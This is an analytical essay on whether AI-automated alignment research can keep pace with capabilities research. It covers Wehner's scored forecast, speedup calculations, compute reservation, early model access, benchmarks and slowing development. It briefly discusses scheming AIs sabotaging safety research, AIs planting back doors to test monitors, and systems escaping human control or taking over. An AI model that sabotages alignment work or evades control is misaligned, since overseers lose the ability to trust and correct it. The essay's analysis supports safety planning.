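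### Wehner's forecast

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster than they are with current tools before safety research does. He compared five areas of safety research, a broader category than alignment, with five areas of capabilities research.

He scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 is the most favorable to a speedup. His own ratings counted for five-eighths of each score, and ratings by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT made up the rest. The averages below come from these scores.

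| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on whether work succeeded | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labor more than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
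| Papers and code to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.4 |

Four of the five capabilities areas scored higher than every safety area:

| Safety area | Score | Capabilities area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.9 | Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools) | 7.4 |
| AI control (using untrustworthy AI safely) | 5.8 | Efficiency of training and running models | 7.1 |
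| Interpretability | 5.5 | Producing and selecting training data | 6.2 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work people can't fully check) | 4.8 | Training after the main run | 6.2 |
| Alignment theory | 4.0 | Algorithms for the main training run | 5.4 |

The forecast already includes the labor argument, and safety's advantage on that factor nearly cancels capabilities' advantage on feedback. Most of the remaining gap comes from engineering, scheming and company incentives. The two groups would tie only if the labor factor's weight rose from 2.5 to about 5.4.

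Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, objected that the AIs doing the research may well not be scheming. If they aren't, alignment might keep pace with capabilities. Wehner answered that removing the scheming factor would not change his conclusion. His scores support this, since capabilities would still lead by about 0.9 points instead of 1.2.

Shah also objects, more convincingly, that feedback in capabilities research could get slower as AI improves. Once an AI can do most tasks that take a week, developers may need a week or more to find out whether a change has improved it, unless they find quick substitutes for long tests. Researchers who make models cheaper to run would avoid this problem because they hold the model's ability constant. Shah thinks safety research depends less on long tests, partly because researchers could never run the most natural one, which is to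 give an AI enough power to take over and see whether it does. But some alignment failures may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, so the difference could be smaller than he expects.

Other readers questioned the assumption that capabilities research needs less creativity. All five of Wehner's capabilities areas improve on the current kind of language model, but some of the largest past advances came from new designs, such as the transformer behind those models. Wehner agreed that his forecast would be much less relevant if the next big advance were a new design. Another reader suggested that mediocre work is more useful in some areas than others. A thousand clumsy attempts by an AI to plant a back door can help researchers test a monitor, but mediocre ideas for training a model are nearly worthless even in large numbers.

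The weighted average also lets one strength make up for any weakness. Alignment theory scored 10 out of 10 for depending on labor but only 1.4 for feedback. Extra labor helps little if nobody can tell good work from bad, so the field's total of 4.0 may be too high. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take its conclusions lightly. The forecast is most useful as a list of what would have to change.

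### An example with two fields

A simple calculation can show how much depends on equal researcher uplift. Suppose, purely for illustration, that both fields follow the rule Greenblatt proposed for capabilities research, but with different exponents:

speedup = (researcher uplift)^a × (increase in research compute)^(1 − a)

This example uses Greenblatt's 0.55 as the exponent on labor, a, for capabilities research and assumes 0.75 for alignment, to represent a field that depends more on labor. If AI tools multiplied every researcher's output by ten and research compute stayed the same, capabilities research would go 3.5 times as fast and alignment 5.6 times as fast.

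However, if alignment researchers get only a threefold uplift, about a third of what capabilities researchers get, their field goes 2.3 times faster and falls behind. Because alignment depends more on labor, its researchers could match the pace of capabilities research with an uplift of about 5.4, a little over half of what capabilities researchers get.

Alignment's uplift could easily be lower, because agents have done best on problems that a computer can grade. If AI makes researchers ten times faster at gradable work but only twice as fast at hard-to-grade work, and the hard-to-grade work takes up 30% of their time, the average uplift is 4.5. That is too low for alignment to keep pace, which would require that share to be no more than about a fifth. Capabilities research also includes hard-to-grade work, and if its uplift were below ten, alignment would need less uplift to keep pace.

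Some evidence also suggests that 0.75 is too high an exponent for alignment research. Stipends make up only 38% of what MATS gives its fellows for living costs and computing. That share probably understates the importance of labor, since the stipend is low by industry standards and some of the computing budget may pay for AI agents. But if alignment's exponent were 0.55, the same as for capabilities research, its advantage would disappear.

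Growth in research compute helps capabilities research more than it helps alignment research. In the next table, the uplift stays at ten and compute triples every year, the rate Kwa estimated.

| Years of compute growth | Capabilities speedup | Alignment speedup, same compute growth | Alignment speedup, no compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 5.6 |
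| 3 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 5.6 |

When uplift and compute growth are the same in both fields, alignment research speeds up more only while uplift exceeds the increase in compute. At these rates, its advantage lasts about two years. If alignment research gets no additional compute, capabilities research overtakes it within a year.

The division of machine labor also matters. Imagine a company with 95 capabilities researchers and five alignment researchers that gains AI agents able to do the work of 900 more. If the agents are divided in the same proportion as the people, both fields have ten times as much labor. If only 1% of the agents work on alignment, it has 2.8 times as much labor and moves 2.2 times as fast, while capabilities research moves 3.6 times as fast. Alignment would need about 2.5% of the agents to keep pace, half its share of the human staff. This assumes that an agent is as useful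 in alignment as in capabilities research, which is the point in dispute.

Anthropic has published one of the few relevant figures, an estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development done by AI took about 12%. If AI agents were divided the same way as the company's compute, alignment would easily get its 2.5%, although safety work includes more than alignment research.

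### Faster but still too late

Even if alignment research speeds up more than capabilities research, it may not finish in time. Suppose that, at today's pace, capabilities research is 10 years from producing a system that could escape human control, and alignment research is 20 years from being able to make such a system safe. If capabilities research becomes 3.5 times faster and alignment research 5.6 times faster, the system arrives in about 2.9 years and the alignment work takes about 3.6, roughly nine months too long. To finish in time, alignment research would have to speed up at least twice as much as capabilities research, because it has twice as many years of work left.

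Some alignment work may also have to happen in a fixed order. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps align the next, and people hand over more of the work each time. They hope the next model will never be much more capable than the agents studying it. Ten generations would require ten rounds of research, and extra agents can't begin the tenth round before the ninth model exists. If capabilities research goes five times faster and developers release models as soon as they are ready, alignment researchers have a fifth of the time for each round. The plan also requires that the first generation of agents not be scheming.

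*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how much safety research would be enough. Its numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimated that development at full speed would take 18 months to get from the automation of software engineering to AI that is better than top experts at almost everything, and that going this fast would carry a 75% chance of losing control of AI.

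Gan asks whether a regulator could keep the monthly risk close to 1% while delaying development by no more than a year. Without additional safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If an AI company used all its compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together would take about 17 months. Development can take at most 30 months, so if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no division of compute could meet both limits.

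Nobody has measured that productivity, and the 75% is a judgment, so these numbers only illustrate the calculation. The answer depends on how much safety research is needed and how productive it is, whether or not alignment research has sped up more than capabilities research.

### Reserving compute and machine labor

Compute reserved for alignment can be used to run experiments or agents. In the example above, doubling the chips for alignment experiments would speed up the field by 19%. Using the extra chips to double the number of agents instead would speed it up by as much as 68%, if the additional agents were as useful as the first. The best use therefore depends on whether researchers are short of chips for experiments or of people to do the work.

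The AI Futures Project has suggested a rule that would reserve 25% of a company's compute for published safety research and 70% for customers. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research, compared with 50% in Gan's full-speed scenario. In Gan's model, the pace of capabilities research rises with the square root of its compute, so the rule would at first cut that pace to about a third of its former speed, and much of the rule's benefit would come from this slowdown.

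Gan's other paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Only the second option delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time. Which source is better depends partly on whether customers could use the chips after the most intense period of research ended. In the main scenario, moving more compute from customers to safety, especially early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Knowledge gained early is worth more because it protects every later model.

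By late 2026, companies had done more to measure how they used their compute than to reserve it for alignment research. The best-known commitment was OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute and says Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators could then check such figures, but publishing them doesn't commit Anthropic to any minimum.

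### Giving safety researchers new models first

Wehner suggests that a company use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. This would give alignment researchers better machine labor without requiring more chips. A one-month delay would have a small effect. If uplift doubled every year, for example, capabilities researchers would have an uplift of 9.4 when alignment researchers had 10. Capabilities research would then go 3.4 times faster instead of 3.5.

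A longer delay would matter more. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which companies do AI research with nine-month-old models. If only capabilities research had to follow this rule, its uplift would fall to about 5.9 and its speedup to 2.7, while alignment's would stay at 5.6. But a company that expected a rival to ignore the rule would have a strong reason to break it, and someone outside the company would need to see which models its researchers were using.

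Early access could also help researchers outside the companies. But Anthropic plans to give evaluators access so they can verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor its measurements. That would help with oversight but would not give independent alignment researchers a more capable assistant.

### Turning alignment problems into tests

Better benchmarks address the shortage of validation, the factor on which Wehner's safety areas lag furthest behind his capabilities areas after weighting. If the safety areas scored as well on feedback as the others, nearly all of the gap in his forecast would disappear. He also recommends building models with known faults, so that researchers can check whether a method finds or removes them.

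Anthropic has taken this approach furthest, with tests of ten kinds of misbehavior. Chen and colleagues warn that such benchmarks need continual work, because problems that are hard for one model become too easy for the next. They checked for damage to only three of the models' other abilities (math, college-level knowledge and following instructions), so a method could have harmed others.

Companies have a commercial reason to build some of these tests, since customers want agents that can't be tricked into leaking data. *which technical ai safety fields are going to be automated* considers both economic incentive and how easily researchers can verify results. Both factors favor work on problems that already embarrass companies over work on whether a future model will seek power. A benchmark can make the neglected problem easier to work on, but somebody must first decide what counts as evidence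 about it, and for some tasks no safe test exists.

### Training people to direct the work

Additional senior researchers would relieve the shortage of research judgment, including on problems that can't be turned into benchmarks. But adding them takes much longer than moving chips. In the example where a dangerous system arrives in 2.8 years, someone who starts a five-year doctorate now would finish too late. Recruiting experienced people, as Anthropic does through its residency, could help sooner.

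Existing experts can also apply their judgment to more research. Wehner recommends that they write detailed research proposals for AI to carry out and concentrate on the conceptual work that AI does worst. He also wants them to publish failed experiments and notes on how they reached their decisions, because AI systems have relatively little publicly available safety research to learn from. He is most enthusiastic about starting now to build tools that automate safety research, so that the tools are ready when better models arrive, though he accepts that they could also speed up capabilities research.

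### Slowing capabilities research

Slowing capabilities research can also help alignment research catch up, by leaving more time to train people and do work that has to happen in sequence. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. It says that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. By September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed that AI development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

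A pause in capabilities research could delay progress less than its critics fear, because compute keeps growing during it. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a company that spent that year on safety could then run its original capabilities program with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The rest could continue to support safety research and serve customers. Every new model would still arrive a year late, which a company could accept only if its rivals were more than a year behind or had agreed to wait as well.

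Any agreement would need a way to check how companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job and auditors check the logs. In their example of a slowdown, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, auditors could easily confirm the drop from 66% to 20%, but would find it much harder to tell whether a company had raised its safety research from 5% to 10%.
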